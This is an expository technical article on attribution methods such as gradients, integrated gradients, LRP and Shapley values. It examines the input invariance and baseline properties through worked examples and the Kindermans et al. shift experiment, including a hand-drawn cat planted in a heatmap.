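# Input invariance and linearity as requirements on attribution methods, for neural networks and for optimisation models

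## What attribution methods compute and why properties are demanded of them

An attribution method scores each component of a model's input for its contribution to the model's output. The components are pixels in an image classifier, for example, or facts about the customer in a model that sets insurance premiums. Researchers developed most of these methods for deep neural networks, whose behaviour nobody can read off from their weights. Different methods often give different scores for the same prediction, so researchers also study which properties a method ought to have and whether the answer depends on the kind of model. This dependence began to matter in practice when researchers applied the methods to models other than neural networks, such as the linear programs that planners use to schedule power grids and allocate scarce resources.

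*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a standard definition of attribution. The model is a function f of n numbers, x = (x₁, …, xₙ) is the input being explained, and x′ is a baseline input used for comparison. An attribution is a list of n numbers, the i-th of which is the contribution of xᵢ to f(x) relative to x′. The definition does not specify what "contribution" means, and each method defines it differently.

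### Six ways to compute a score

A small network from the appendix of the same paper is enough to compare them. Write ReLU(z) for the larger of z and 0, the commonest building block of modern networks, and let

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU( ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂) ).

At the input (3, 1) the output is 1, and at the baseline (0, 0) it is 0.

The gradient, also called saliency, is the slope of the output in each input at x:

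aᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ.

Gradient times input multiplies that slope by the input's value, which in a linear model is just coefficient times value:

aᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ.

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, averages the slope along the straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies by the distance that the input has moved:

aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ ( x′ + α(x − x′) ) dα.

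In the example, the output is zero along the first half of the line, and its slopes are 1 and −1 along the second half. The average slopes are therefore ½ and −½, and the scores are 1.5 and −0.5.

Occlusion replaces one input with a reference value, usually zero, and records how much the output falls:

aᵢ = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ set to 0).

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output and hands it back through the network, each neuron j splitting its share Rⱼ among the neurons that feed it in proportion to what they sent:

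Rᵢ = Σⱼ ( zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ ) · Rⱼ, where zᵢⱼ is the activation of neuron i times the weight from i to j.

Shapley-value methods come from cooperative game theory, and they average the change that an input makes when it joins the others, over every order in which the inputs could arrive:

aᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

Here S runs over the groups of inputs that do not contain i, and v(S) is the output when only the inputs in S are "present". Absence can be defined in different ways. The simplest is to set absent inputs to their baseline values, while *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) uses the expected output given the inputs in S.

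For the network above, with zero as the baseline wherever a method needs one, a calculation by hand gives these scores:

| Method | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Occlusion | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| LRP | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Shapley values | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

The three methods whose scores sum to 1 agree partly by luck. Sundararajan and colleagues give another example, the function min(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Integrated gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is smaller than x₂ all along the line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values assign half to each, because raising either one alone leaves the output at 0. The researchers comment that preferring one result over the other seems somewhat subjective.

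### The baseline

People assign credit to a cause by comparing what happened with a case in which the cause is absent, and the baseline represents that case. Sundararajan and colleagues use a black image as the baseline for image networks and a vector of zeros for text networks. They recommend a baseline that carries no signal of its own and for which the model's output is near zero.

Some methods have an implicit baseline. Gradient times input is integrated gradients with a baseline of zero and only one term in the average. Lundberg and Lee note that LRP is equivalent to DeepLIFT, which propagates differences from a reference input, if all of DeepLIFT's reference activations are fixed at zero. Of the six methods, only the plain gradient does not compare the input with a baseline.

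The choice of baseline can change the attributions substantially. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give the example of f = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). Integrated gradients attributes 1/2 to each input with the baseline (0, 0), but 0 to x₁ and 1 to x₂ with the baseline (1, 0). Both results are valid. In the second case, x₁ has the same value in the baseline and the input, so only the change in x₂ remains to be explained.

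### Why researchers turned to axioms

Methods this different are hard to compare by testing because nobody knows the true attribution of a prediction. Sundararajan and colleagues considered the usual tests that do without it. In one, the tester alters the highest-scoring pixels at random and measures how far the model's output drops. A large drop should mean that the method found the pixels that mattered, but the altered images can look unlike anything in the training data, and the output may drop for that reason alone. In another, the tester measures how much of the attribution falls inside a box that a person has drawn around the object. But a network may also use the surroundings. In their picture of a cabbage butterfly, some of the attribution fell on the leaf. They concluded that no empirical test they could think of distinguished a faulty method from a misbehaving model or from the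 side effects of perturbing the data.

Axioms avoid the problem because we can prove whether a method's formula satisfies them without using a dataset. If a method violates a condition that any sensible notion of contribution must meet, the fault lies with the method, not the model.

Researchers can create some ground truth for attributions, so the premise that none exists is slightly too strong. Sarpong and Commey describe a protocol by Bastings and colleagues in which researchers plant a telltale word in the training texts, check that the model relies on it, and then see whether a method ranks that word near the top. This works for planted features, but it does not establish how large the scores should be or what the right scores are for an ordinary prediction, so there is still a case for axioms.

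Axioms can conflict, however. The same survey cites a result by Bilodeau and colleagues that no attribution method can satisfy a certain small set of reasonable-looking requirements at once. Requiring a property that sounds harmless may therefore rule out a more important one, so each requirement needs a justification.

### Sensitivity, completeness and implementation invariance

Sensitivity has two parts. The first requires that if an input and a baseline differ in only one component and produce different outputs, that component receives a nonzero score. The gradient can violate this requirement. Let f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with baseline 0 and input 2. The output rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 1 and is flat afterwards, so the gradient at 2 is zero and x gets no credit. Gradient times input also gives zero. Integrated gradients averages the slope between baseline and input, which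 is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second, and multiplies by 2, which gives 1. Smooth functions can cause a similar problem. For 1 − e^(−5x), Sarpong and Commey calculate that the output rises by about 0.993 between 0 and 1, while the slope at 1 is only about 0.034.

The second part is the converse, that a component on which the function does not depend must score zero. A network can contain an input without depending on it. For example, a network that computes x₁ + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(x₂) always outputs x₁. The plain LRP rule gives x₂ two shares that cancel, but some variants of LRP amplify positive contributions. If such a variant doubles them at the output, x₂ gets a third of the credit at the input (1, 1), even though it cannot affect the output.

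Completeness requires the scores to add up to f(x) − f(x′). In the table above the output changed by 1, so integrated gradients, LRP and Shapley values pass and the other three fail. Integrated gradients passes in general because, as α runs from 0 to 1, the output changes at the rate Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ, and the integral of that rate equals both the total change and the sum of the scores. Sundararajan and colleagues think completeness is clearly desirable when the output matters as a number, as with an insurance premium, and not just as a way to pick the top label. Completeness also implies the first part of sensitivity, provided that components at their baseline value score zero, because the score of the one component that changed must then equal the whole change in output.

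Implementation invariance requires two models that compute the same function to receive the same attributions. The example network has a twin,

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU( ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂) ).

The total input to the last neuron differs between f and g only when x₁ is below 1, and there both outputs are zero, so f and g agree everywhere. Gradients depend only on the function, so integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both. LRP also depends on how the network computes the function. In f, the last neuron receives 3 and −1 from the two neurons below it, and LRP divides its output of 1 into 1.5 and −0.5. In g, the last neuron receives 2 and −1, and LRP divides the same output into 2 and −1. This matters in practice because training can produce either set of weights, depending on the initial weights.

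Sundararajan and colleagues conclude that LRP and DeepLIFT break the axiom. Sarpong and Commey rate both as invariant under conditions, which for LRP means standard rules on certain architectures. The pair above is a counterexample even under the plain LRP rule, so those conditions must at least exclude networks with added constants like the −1. On ReLU networks without such constants, one common version of LRP reduces to gradient times input, which is invariant, so the two conclusions are compatible.

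### Two further properties, and a different kind of model

*The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017) proposed input invariance, the requirement that attributions stay the same when the input data is transformed and the model is adjusted to keep its predictions unchanged. Linearity, which Sundararajan and colleagues list among their axioms, requires the attributions for a weighted sum of models to equal the same weighted sum of the individual models' attributions.

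Both proposals were designed for neural networks. A linear program is instead the problem of choosing numbers x to maximise w·x subject to Ax ≤ b, where A, b and w are given. For example, suppose a factory chooses how much to make of two products, which sell for 1 and 2 per unit, so w = (1, 2). The constraints Ax ≤ b are the limits on labour and steel and the requirement that output not be negative. Each unit of either product takes one hour of labour, and the factory has 8 hours. Each unit of the first product takes two kilos of steel and each unit of the second takes one, from a stock of 10. The best plan is to make none of the first product and 8 units of the second, which earns 16, uses all the labour and leaves 2 kilos of steel.

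In a network, x is the input, but in a linear program x is the decision, and the inputs that an attribution method scores are the eight numbers in A, b and w. From these numbers, the objective map returns the optimal value, which is 16 for the factory, and the solution map returns the optimal decision, (0, 8). The gradient of the objective map with respect to the labour limit is 2, because one more hour makes one more unit of the second product, which sells for 2. The gradient with respect to the steel limit is 0. The solution map is harder to work with because the optimal decision may not be unique. If the first product also sold for 2, then (0, 8), (2, 6) and every weighted average of the two would earn 16, and the solution map would return whichever plan the solver picked.

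An integer program also requires the decisions to be whole numbers. If the factory had 8.5 hours of labour, it would make 8.5 units of the second product and earn 17 under the linear program. Under the integer program, it would still make 8 units and earn 16, and the optimal value would stay at 16 until the factory had 9 hours.

*Machines Explaining Linear Programs* (Steinmann, Zečević and colleagues, 2022) argues that even a model written out in full needs explaining, because the relation between the input numbers and the resulting plan is hard to see. It applies four of the methods above to the two maps. *Elucidating linear programs by neural encodings* (2025) gives the same reason, but it mostly keeps A, b and w fixed and uses the attribution method to explain a neural network trained on candidate plans.

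Steinmann and colleagues examine sensitivity, completeness and implementation invariance on linear programs at some length, but give input invariance and linearity two sentences. They write that these properties "are especially desirable if the model has an NN-like structure" (NN is short for neural network) and are therefore less important for linear programs. They offer no argument or example for this claim, and it is not obvious, since one can state both properties for any function of several numbers, with or without layers.

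## Input invariance: shifting the data without changing the predictions

The numbers that represent a picture are partly a matter of convention. A programmer can store black pixels as 0 and white pixels as 1, or black as −1 and white as 0. A network can classify equally well under either convention if its parameters match. Input invariance requires that the explanation of a prediction not depend on the convention.

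Kindermans and colleagues word the requirement more broadly. A saliency method (another name for an attribution method) should "mirror the sensitivity of the model with respect to transformations of the input". Taken literally, this also asks for scores that change whenever a transformation does affect the model. Their experiments deal only with transformations that do not affect it, and Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, restate the property in that narrower form. In symbols, let T be a transformation of the data, f₁ the original model and f₂ a model adjusted so that f₂(T(x)) = f₁(x) for every x. Write a(f, x) for the list of scores that a method gives to model f at input x. The method satisfies input invariance for T if

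a(f₂, T(x)) = a(f₁, x).

Kindermans and colleagues present input invariance as a second invariance axiom alongside implementation invariance, with which it is easily confused. Implementation invariance concerns two networks that compute the same function and receive the same input. Input invariance concerns two networks that compute different functions but give the same output when each receives the data in its own encoding. The adjusted network would generally give a different output if it received the original image. Integrated gradients with a fixed baseline always satisfies implementation invariance but can fail input invariance.

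Kindermans and colleagues presented the work in 2017 at a workshop of the NIPS machine-learning conference. A version with the same title and the same eight authors appeared in 2019 as chapter 14 of a Springer book on explainable AI. The construction and results below come from the 2017 preprint.

### Absorbing a shift in the biases

The transformation adds the same vector m, which has one number for each pixel, to every image in the dataset, so that x becomes x + m.

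A neuron in the first layer receives w·x + c, where w holds its weights and c is a constant, its bias. Now replace c with c − w·m. On the shifted image, the neuron receives

w·(x + m) + c − w·m = w·x + c,

which is what it received before. Do this for every neuron in the first layer, each with its own w, and leave the rest of the network alone. The later layers see only the activations of the first layer. Those have not changed, so nothing further up changes either, and the output is the same for every image. The input gradients are the same too. The second network computes f₂(x) = f₁(x − m), so its slopes at x + m are the slopes of the first network at x.

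The second network is not trained, and it differs from the first only in its first-layer biases. This is a strength of the design, because two networks trained separately on the two encodings would end up with different weights, and any difference between their explanations could come from those weights.

For example, a single neuron ReLU(x₁ + x₂) outputs 4 for the input (3, 1). Subtracting 1 from both inputs throughout the data gives m = (−1, −1) and w·m = −2. The bias therefore rises from 0 to 2, and the adjusted model is ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 2). The input (3, 1) becomes (2, 0), but the output is still 4 and the slope for each input is still 1.

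### The experiment on handwritten digits

Kindermans and colleagues used MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, with light strokes on a black background. Their first network takes pixel values between 0 and 1. It is a multi-layer perceptron, in which every neuron feeds every neuron in the next layer, with three layers of 1,024 ReLU units. They trained it for 10 epochs (passes through the training images) by stochastic gradient descent. For the second network, they set m to −1 at every pixel, so that values run from −1 to 0, and corrected the biases. Both networks classify 98.3% of the images correctly, as they must if their outputs are identical. This is below the state of the art, but the construction does not depend on accuracy.

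The paper at one point calls this network convolutional, which does not fit its own description of the network. A convolutional layer slides a small filter across the image and uses the same bias at every position. That bias can absorb a shift that is equal for all pixels, except perhaps at the edges, where many networks pad the image with zeros that do not shift. It cannot cancel a shift that varies across the image, because w·m then differs from position to position. A fully connected first layer can absorb any m, and the later experiments rely on that.

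For each method, Kindermans and colleagues drew a heatmap, a picture of the scores, for a digit under the first network and another for the shifted digit under the second. A method passes if the two are identical. Four of the methods they tried need introducing:

- Guided Backprop computes a gradient but discards negative values on the way back through each ReLU.
- PatternNet works its way back through the network in a similar fashion, with patterns estimated from the training data in place of the weights.
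- Deep Taylor Decomposition hands the output back layer by layer, as layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) does, and measures each neuron's inputs from a reference that its inventors call the root point. PatternAttribution is one way of choosing that root.
- SmoothGrad averages the scores of some other method over noisy copies of the input.

| Method | Shift of −1 at every pixel | Reason |
|---|---|---|
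| Gradient | Passes | Both networks have the same slopes |
| Guided Backprop | Passes | It uses the weights and the pattern of active neurons, and neither changes |
| PatternNet | Passes | It uses patterns that the two networks share |
| Gradient times input | Fails | The slope stays the same, but the input that multiplies it has moved |
| Integrated gradients, smallest pixel value as baseline | Passes | The baseline moves with the data |
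| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | Fails | The input moves and the baseline does not |
| Deep Taylor Decomposition, zero root (equivalent to LRP) | Fails | The shares depend on the input values, which have moved |
| Deep Taylor Decomposition, PatternAttribution root | Passes | The shares depend on covariances, which a constant does not affect |
| SmoothGrad | Same as the method it wraps | It only averages that method's scores |

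### Why the failures happen

Gradient times input changes by mᵢ times the slope. For the single neuron, the scores go from (3, 1) to (2, 0). On MNIST, the shift changes which pixels can receive credit, because a pixel with the value 0 always scores 0. In the first encoding, the black background pixels are 0, so only the strokes of the digit can receive credit. In the second encoding, the fully white pixels are 0, so they receive none, while the background can. Kindermans and colleagues repeat the objection of Smilkov and colleagues, who invented SmoothGrad, that multiplying by the input restricts attribution to nonzero inputs without justification.

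Integrated gradients with a zero baseline fails input invariance for a related reason. Zero means black in the first encoding and white in the second, so one heatmap compares the network's response to the digit with its response to a black image, and the other compares it with the response to a white image. In the example with one neuron, the scores again go from (3, 1) to (2, 0). The output at zero is 0 in the first model and 2 in the second, so completeness holds both times, and checking that the scores add up correctly would not reveal the problem.

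If the baseline is the smallest pixel value in the dataset, the shift changes it from 0 to −1. The distances from baseline to input do not change, so the neuron's scores stay at (3, 1). Kindermans and colleagues call this baseline a black image because it is black in either encoding.

LRP fails input invariance only in its last step, from the first layer down to the pixels. Above that step, the activations and shares are the same in both networks. The last step divides each neuron's score among the pixels in proportion to weight times pixel value, and the shift changes the pixel values. LRP divides the single neuron's score of 4 into (3, 1) before the shift and (4, 0) after it.

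The experiment did not include occlusion or Shapley values, but the same arithmetic applies to them. If an absent input is set to zero, both methods give (3, 1) before the shift and (2, 0) after it. The shift does not affect Lundberg and Lee's version of Shapley values, which averages an absent input over the data, because the data have shifted too.

### PatternAttribution and SmoothGrad

PatternAttribution is the one method in the experiments that decomposes the output and also survives every shift that Kindermans and colleagues tried, so its formula deserves a closer look. Deep Taylor Decomposition passes a neuron's score R down to its inputs by the rule

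Rᵢ = wᵢ (xᵢ − rᵢ) / (w·x) · R,

where r is the root point. With r = 0 this is the LRP rule. PatternAttribution instead sets r = x − p(w·x), where p is a vector with w·p = 1. Kindermans and colleagues describe this as following the natural direction of variation in the data. Put that r into the rule and w·x cancels, which leaves

Rᵢ = wᵢ pᵢ R.

The step that made LRP fail no longer uses the pixel values, and the result depends on the data only through p. For a linear neuron with output y, p is the covariance of x and y, rescaled so that w·p = 1. Covariance measures how two quantities vary together around their averages. Adding a constant to x shifts its average by the same amount, so p stays the same. If the example neuron's two inputs are independent and have the same variance, p is (½, ½) and each input gets an attribution of 2 both before and after the shift.

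The drawback is that the example neuron would split its output evenly for every input, whether (3, 1) or (1, 3), because the proportions come from the dataset and not from the case being explained. In a deeper network, the individual image still influences the attribution through which neurons it activates and how strongly.

The argument is less tight than the paper suggests for neurons with a ReLU. The published formula replaces the covariance with E₊[xy] − E₊[x]·E[y], where E₊ is an average over the cases in which y is positive and E is an average over all cases. Adding m to x changes this quantity by m·(E₊[y] − E[y]), which is zero only if the two averages of y are equal. They are equal for the example neuron if its inputs are never negative, because it is then never switched off, but they generally differ for a neuron that is inactive on some images. The shift would cancel exactly if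 E[y] were also averaged over only the positive cases. Kindermans and colleagues report identical heatmaps, so presumably their code used matching averages or carried the patterns over from the first network.

SmoothGrad is simpler. It adds random noise to the input N times, applies the underlying method a to each noisy copy and averages:

(1/N) Σₖ a(f, x + εₖ), with εₖ drawn from a normal distribution.

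If the underlying method gives the same scores for a noisy image and its shifted counterpart, SmoothGrad's averages also match, at least when both runs use the same random draws. If the scores differ, there is no reason to expect averaging to remove the difference. The heatmaps from Kindermans and colleagues are consistent with this. SmoothGrad passed when they wrapped it around a gradient or signal method (their term for the family of Guided Backprop and PatternNet), PatternAttribution, or integrated gradients with the black baseline. It failed around gradient times input, LRP, and integrated gradients with a zero baseline. SmoothGrad often makes heatmaps look sharper, which may well inspire more confidence, but the added sharpness has no bearing on input invariance.

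### Chequered boxes and a cat

The smallest-pixel baseline passed because the shift m was the same at every pixel. Kindermans and colleagues next made m an image of a chequered box, so that some pixels shift more than others. The baseline is still a single value repeated across the image, so it cannot match a shift that varies between pixels.

To see how, take the single neuron again with m = (−1, 0), so that only the first input shifts, and suppose that the smallest value of each input was 0 before the shift. The input is now (2, 1), the bias is 1 and the output is still 4. The smallest value in the shifted data is −1, so the baseline is (−1, −1). That point is (0, −1) in the old encoding, where x₂ was never negative. Integrated gradients now gives 2.4 and 1.6 instead of 3 and 1.

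On the digits, the chequered boxes appeared in the heatmaps of gradient times input, LRP and integrated gradients with either baseline, but not in those of PatternAttribution. A baseline set to each pixel's minimum would have shifted with the boxes, so it is debatable whether integrated gradients or the choice of baseline was at fault.

The best-known experiment in the paper uses the same weakness to produce an explanation chosen in advance. Suppose someone wants gradient times input to return a particular picture ŝ as the explanation for a particular image x̂. At every pixel, the slope times the shifted value has to equal ŝ:

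∂f₁/∂x · (x̂ + m) = ŝ.

Solving for m gives

m = ŝ / (∂f₁/∂x) − x̂,

with the division done pixel by pixel. For ŝ, Kindermans and colleagues used a hand-drawn cat. They clipped m to values between −0.3 and 0.3 so that the digit would remain visible. Without clipping, they say, the final attribution would show only the cat. The formula needs one image to compute m, but the construction then adds this m to all images and corrects the biases, so the second network classifies every digit just as the first one did.

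The cat appeared in the heatmap for gradient times input, as planned. It also appeared for integrated gradients with both baselines and for LRP, although m was not designed for them. These methods also multiply a term by the pixel values or by the pixels' distance from a baseline, so m affects their heatmaps too. PatternAttribution was the only method whose heatmap did not show the cat.

Doing this in practice would require control over both the preprocessing of the data and the first-layer biases. A model's supplier has that control, unlike an outsider who can only submit images, and could give a customer or an inspector a misleading explanation without changing any predictions. People would soon notice something wrong with an explanation that showed a cat on top of a handwritten digit, but Kindermans and colleagues point out that people cannot inspect an explanation of an audio or language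 model in the same way. They add that these are also the cases where attribution is most needed.

### How far the evidence goes

Input invariance is supposed to hold for every input, so a single counterexample shows that a method violates it, and the experiments include one for each method that failed. The algebra would have been enough, since it shows that gradient times input changes by mᵢ times the slope on any dataset. Kindermans and colleagues say their treatment is restricted to showing that at least one transformation causes numerous methods to attribute incorrectly.

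The experiment cannot show how much this matters in ordinary use. Kindermans and colleagues present heatmaps for a few digits but give no aggregate score, such as the share of test images on which the ten highest-scoring pixels change. They also chose a large first shift, equal to the whole range of pixel values. With a shift of 0.01, the heatmaps for gradient times input would still have differed, but probably not visibly.

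Leavitt and Morcos object in general to judging attribution methods by looking at pictures. It does not scale to the number of models, images and settings a researcher would have to check, and it invites cherry-picking, deliberate or not. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) likewise found in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that relying on visual assessment alone can be misleading. The failures themselves are proved, so the objection applies only to impressions of how serious they are.

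The verdicts are also limited to shifts. Suppose the pixel values run from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, and someone divides the first-layer weights by 255 to keep the predictions the same. Each slope is now 255 times smaller, so the plain gradient changes. Gradient times input does not, because the larger input makes up for the smaller slope. This reverses the result for shifts, where the plain gradient passes and gradient times input fails. Kindermans and colleagues warn that the gradient and signal methods pass only when the two networks have identical weights, and they extend this warning to networks that make identical predictions for every input. That goes too far for the plain gradient, since two networks that compute the same function have the same slopes whatever their weights.

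Passing these tests is weak evidence that a method is good. A rule that gave every pixel the same score would pass every test in this section. Adebayo and colleagues found that some existing methods produce scores that are independent of both the model and the process that generated the data. *When Explanations Lie* reports that Guided Backprop, LRP, Deep Taylor Decomposition and PatternAttribution fail a test of whether scores respond to the parameters of a network's later layers. PatternAttribution, which resisted the cat image, therefore does badly on another test that seems at least as basic.

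Later researchers have asked for stability under other changes to the input. Tetkova (2023), in *Robustness of Visual Explanations to Common Data Augmentation Methods*, expects an explanation to keep highlighting the same part of an object when someone alters the image without changing its class. This is closer to what users of an image classifier encounter, but it is a different requirement, because the same network processes the altered image and its internal activations may change considerably. In the construction by Kindermans and colleagues, no activation changes, so a difference in the scores cannot reflect a difference in how the network processed the image.

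### Normalising the data

The remedy that Kindermans and colleagues propose is to normalise the data before computing attributions, in a way that counters the transformation. The usual method is to subtract the average training image from every image. A shift by m moves the average by m as well, so

(x + m) − (average + m) = x − average,

and the network receives the same numbers whichever encoding the data arrived in. One network then serves for both encodings. Because the average is taken pixel by pixel, this removes the chequered boxes and the cat as well as the uniform shift. Subtracting one overall brightness level would remove only the uniform shift.

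They call normalisation far from a systematic treatment, because it would not be enough for some transformations outside their experiments. Many of the methods would pass if the normalisation undid the exact transformation. Dividing each pixel by its standard deviation would undo a change of scale, but neither step undoes a logarithm, or a recoding of red, green and blue into brightness and colour differences.

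Normalisation also protects better against accidental shifts than against deliberate ones. A supplier who wants a cat in the heatmap can add m after the normalisation step and correct the biases as before. Normalisation changes the zero baseline too, from a black image to the average training image. The scores become stable, but they explain how the digit differs from a blurred average of all digits, which may not be what the user wanted to know. Kindermans and colleagues therefore called for research into reference points that guarantee reliability without case-by-case solutions. Eight years later, *Evaluating Sensitivity Consistency of Explanations* (Tan, 2025) still listed sensitivity to the choice of baseline among the known problems.

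## Is a failed shift test a fault of the method or of the baseline?

Integrated gradients passed the shift test on handwritten digits with one baseline and failed it with another. The formula was the same both times, which suggests that the baseline was at fault. A short calculation shows how far this is true, and for which methods.

### Shifting the data moves the baseline

The adjusted model is f₂(z) = f₁(z − m). Apply integrated gradients to it at the shifted input x + m, and shift the baseline as well, from x′ to x′ + m. The score of input i is

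((xᵢ + mᵢ) − (x′ᵢ + mᵢ)) · ∫₀¹ ∂f₂/∂xᵢ ( x′ + m + α(x − x′) ) dα.

In the difference at the front, m cancels. It also cancels inside the integral, because the slope of f₂ at any point is the slope of f₁ at that point minus m. What remains is the score from the original model. Writing IG(f, x, x′) for the list of scores,

IG(f₂, x + m, x′ + m) = IG(f₁, x, x′).

Now suppose that the baseline stays at zero in the new encoding. The point zero there corresponds to −m in the old encoding, so

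IG(f₂, x + m, 0) = IG(f₁, x, −m).

Shifting the data by m while keeping a zero baseline has the same effect as leaving the data unchanged and moving the baseline to −m.

For example, let f₁ = 2x₁ + 3x₂ + 1, with the input (1, 0.5), and let the shift be m = (−1, −1). The adjusted model is f₂ = 2x₁ + 3x₂ + 6, and the input becomes (0, −0.5). Both models output 4.5 and have the gradient (2, 3). Because the models are linear, gradient times input gives the same scores as integrated gradients with a zero baseline.

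| Model and input | Baseline | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ at (1, 0.5) | (0, 0) | 2 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| f₂ at (0, −0.5) | (0, 0) | 0 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| f₂ at (0, −0.5) | (−1, −1) | 2 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| f₁ at (1, 0.5) | (1, 1) | 0 | −1.5 | −1.5 |

Shifting the baseline along with the inputs restores the original scores, and using (1, 1) as the baseline for f₁ produces the "wrong" scores even when the inputs aren't shifted. If 0 is black and 1 is white in the first encoding, x₂ is a mid-grey pixel. In the same model, it raises the output by 1.5 compared with a black pixel and lowers it by 1.5 compared with a white one.

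Gradient times input and integrated gradients with a zero baseline do not always agree. According to the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), they are equal for nonnegatively homogeneous models, in which multiplying all inputs by a nonnegative number multiplies the output by the same number. ReLU networks without biases have this property, but a shift generally removes it because the adjusted network needs biases. For example, both methods give (3, 1) for ReLU(x₁ + x₂) at (3, 1). If 1 is added to both inputs, the input becomes (4, 2) and the adjusted model is ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2). Gradient times input then gives (4, 2), while integrated gradients gives about (2.67, 1.33) because the neuron is inactive for the first third of the line from zero to the input.

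The same reasoning applies to occlusion and Shapley values with a fixed replacement value, because replacing a shifted input with zero means replacing the original input with −mᵢ. It also explains how Kindermans and colleagues could make a picture of a cat appear in a heatmap. If we multiply the gradient by the input's difference from a baseline, instead of by the input, then the baseline x̂ − ŝ/slope gives the image x̂ exactly the scores ŝ wherever the slope is not zero. Anyone who can choose the baseline can therefore produce the cat heatmap for the original network, and shifting the data only makes that choice hard to notice.

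### Two baselines, two questions

If a shift is a change of baseline, the shift test compares attributions made against two different baselines. On the digits, one heatmap was computed relative to a black image and the other relative to a white one. The two need not agree, so on this view the difference between them is not an error.

Sarpong and Commey come close to making this objection. In their scheme, choosing a reference point answers the question "Compared to what?" They also hold that asking which of two differing explanations is correct is usually ill-posed, because it amounts to asking which set of axioms one prefers. They say this about two different methods, but it applies at least as well to one method with two baselines.

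Kindermans and colleagues partly support the objection themselves. They call the reference point a hyperparameter, a setting chosen before running the method, and write that a reasonable choice depends on the domain and the task. They also ran integrated gradients and Deep Taylor Decomposition on photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, with two reference points for each method. The heatmaps differed visibly although nobody had shifted the data, so the difference cannot be a failure of input invariance. It comes from the choice of reference point, and the identity above implies that the failures under a shift do too.

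The objection is convincing for integrated gradients, because the user chooses the baseline and can shift it with the data. It is weaker for gradient times input and for layer-wise relevance propagation in its usual form, because both have a built-in baseline of zero that the user cannot adjust. Subtracting a baseline from the input first would repair gradient times input, but the result is a different method. For these two methods, the shift test reveals a fault in the method, or at least an assumption that is not explicit in the formula.

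### When nobody chose the baseline

Even with integrated gradients, users often accept a default baseline and so have not chosen the question they are asking. An all-zeros baseline seemed to be common practice when Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) examined the subject in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, and Sarpong and Commey still list it as the choice in many gradient implementations. *GANMEX* (2021) reports that most existing methods use a uniform-value baseline by default and that researchers typically choose it as an afterthought. In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe the typical baseline as a black image in one passage and as a zero matrix in another, which are the same only if the encoding stores black as zero.

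The image that a zero baseline represents depends on the preprocessing. If the program divides pixel values by 255, zero is black. If it rescales them to run from −1 to 1, zero is mid-grey, and if it subtracts the average training image, zero is that average. A user who leaves the baseline at its default of zero therefore compares the input with an image determined by the preprocessing code, and whoever wrote that code may not have known that anyone would compute attributions.

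Integrated gradients gives no credit to an input that equals its baseline value, even when that value matters to the prediction. Sturmfels and colleagues imagine a model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If a patient's recorded level is 0, a zero baseline assigns blood sugar no importance, although such a level would be fatal. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) describes a similar problem in photographs of skin. Black is strongly associated with melanoma, but a dark lesion differs so little from a black baseline that it gets almost no credit. If the same pipeline had first subtracted the average image, a zero baseline would have represented average skin, and the lesion could have received a large share of the credit.

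A defender can answer that attributions are supposed to depend on the baseline, but this defence works only if the baseline represents absence. Sturmfels and colleagues note that nobody wants the method to highlight absent features, and the baseline defines absence. A blood sugar of zero does not represent absence, and neither does a black patch in a collection of skin photographs.

The fault therefore lies in fixing the baseline of integrated gradients as a number, not in the formula. Zero represents a different image in each encoding. If the baseline is instead defined by what it represents, such as a black image or the average patient, its numerical value will shift with the data.

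### Baselines that follow the data

The identity gives a criterion for any rule that picks baselines. If the data shift by m, the baseline must shift by m too. Sturmfels and colleagues discuss several alternatives to a constant colour. Their maximum-distance baseline sets each pixel to the end of the valid range farther from its actual value. They also consider a blurred copy of the input, uniform random noise, and Gaussian noise centred on the input. Expected gradients, a method by Erion and colleagues, averages integrated-gradients scores over many baselines, usually training images. Applying the criterion by hand gives the following results.

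| Baseline | Same shift at every pixel | Shift that varies between pixels |
|---|---|---|
| All zeros | Fails | Fails |
| Smallest value in the dataset, at every pixel | Passes | Fails |
| Maximum distance | Passes | Fails |
| Blurred input | Passes | Fails |
| Uniform noise | Passes | Fails |
| Gaussian noise around the input | Passes | Passes |
| Training images (expected gradients) | Passes | Passes |

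These results assume that both runs use the same random draws, that the user updates the range of valid pixel values after the shift, and that clipping to this range does not alter the Gaussian noise. The blurred baseline fails in the last column because blurring the shifted image also blurs m.

Passing the shift test is weak evidence that a baseline is good. The maximum-distance image contains a lot of information about the original, so it represents missing information poorly. The blurred baseline favours pixels that differ from their neighbours. A single noise image can happen to match the input at some pixels, which then receive no credit. Expected gradients avoids this problem by averaging over many baselines, but it needs more samples than integrated gradients before its scores settle.

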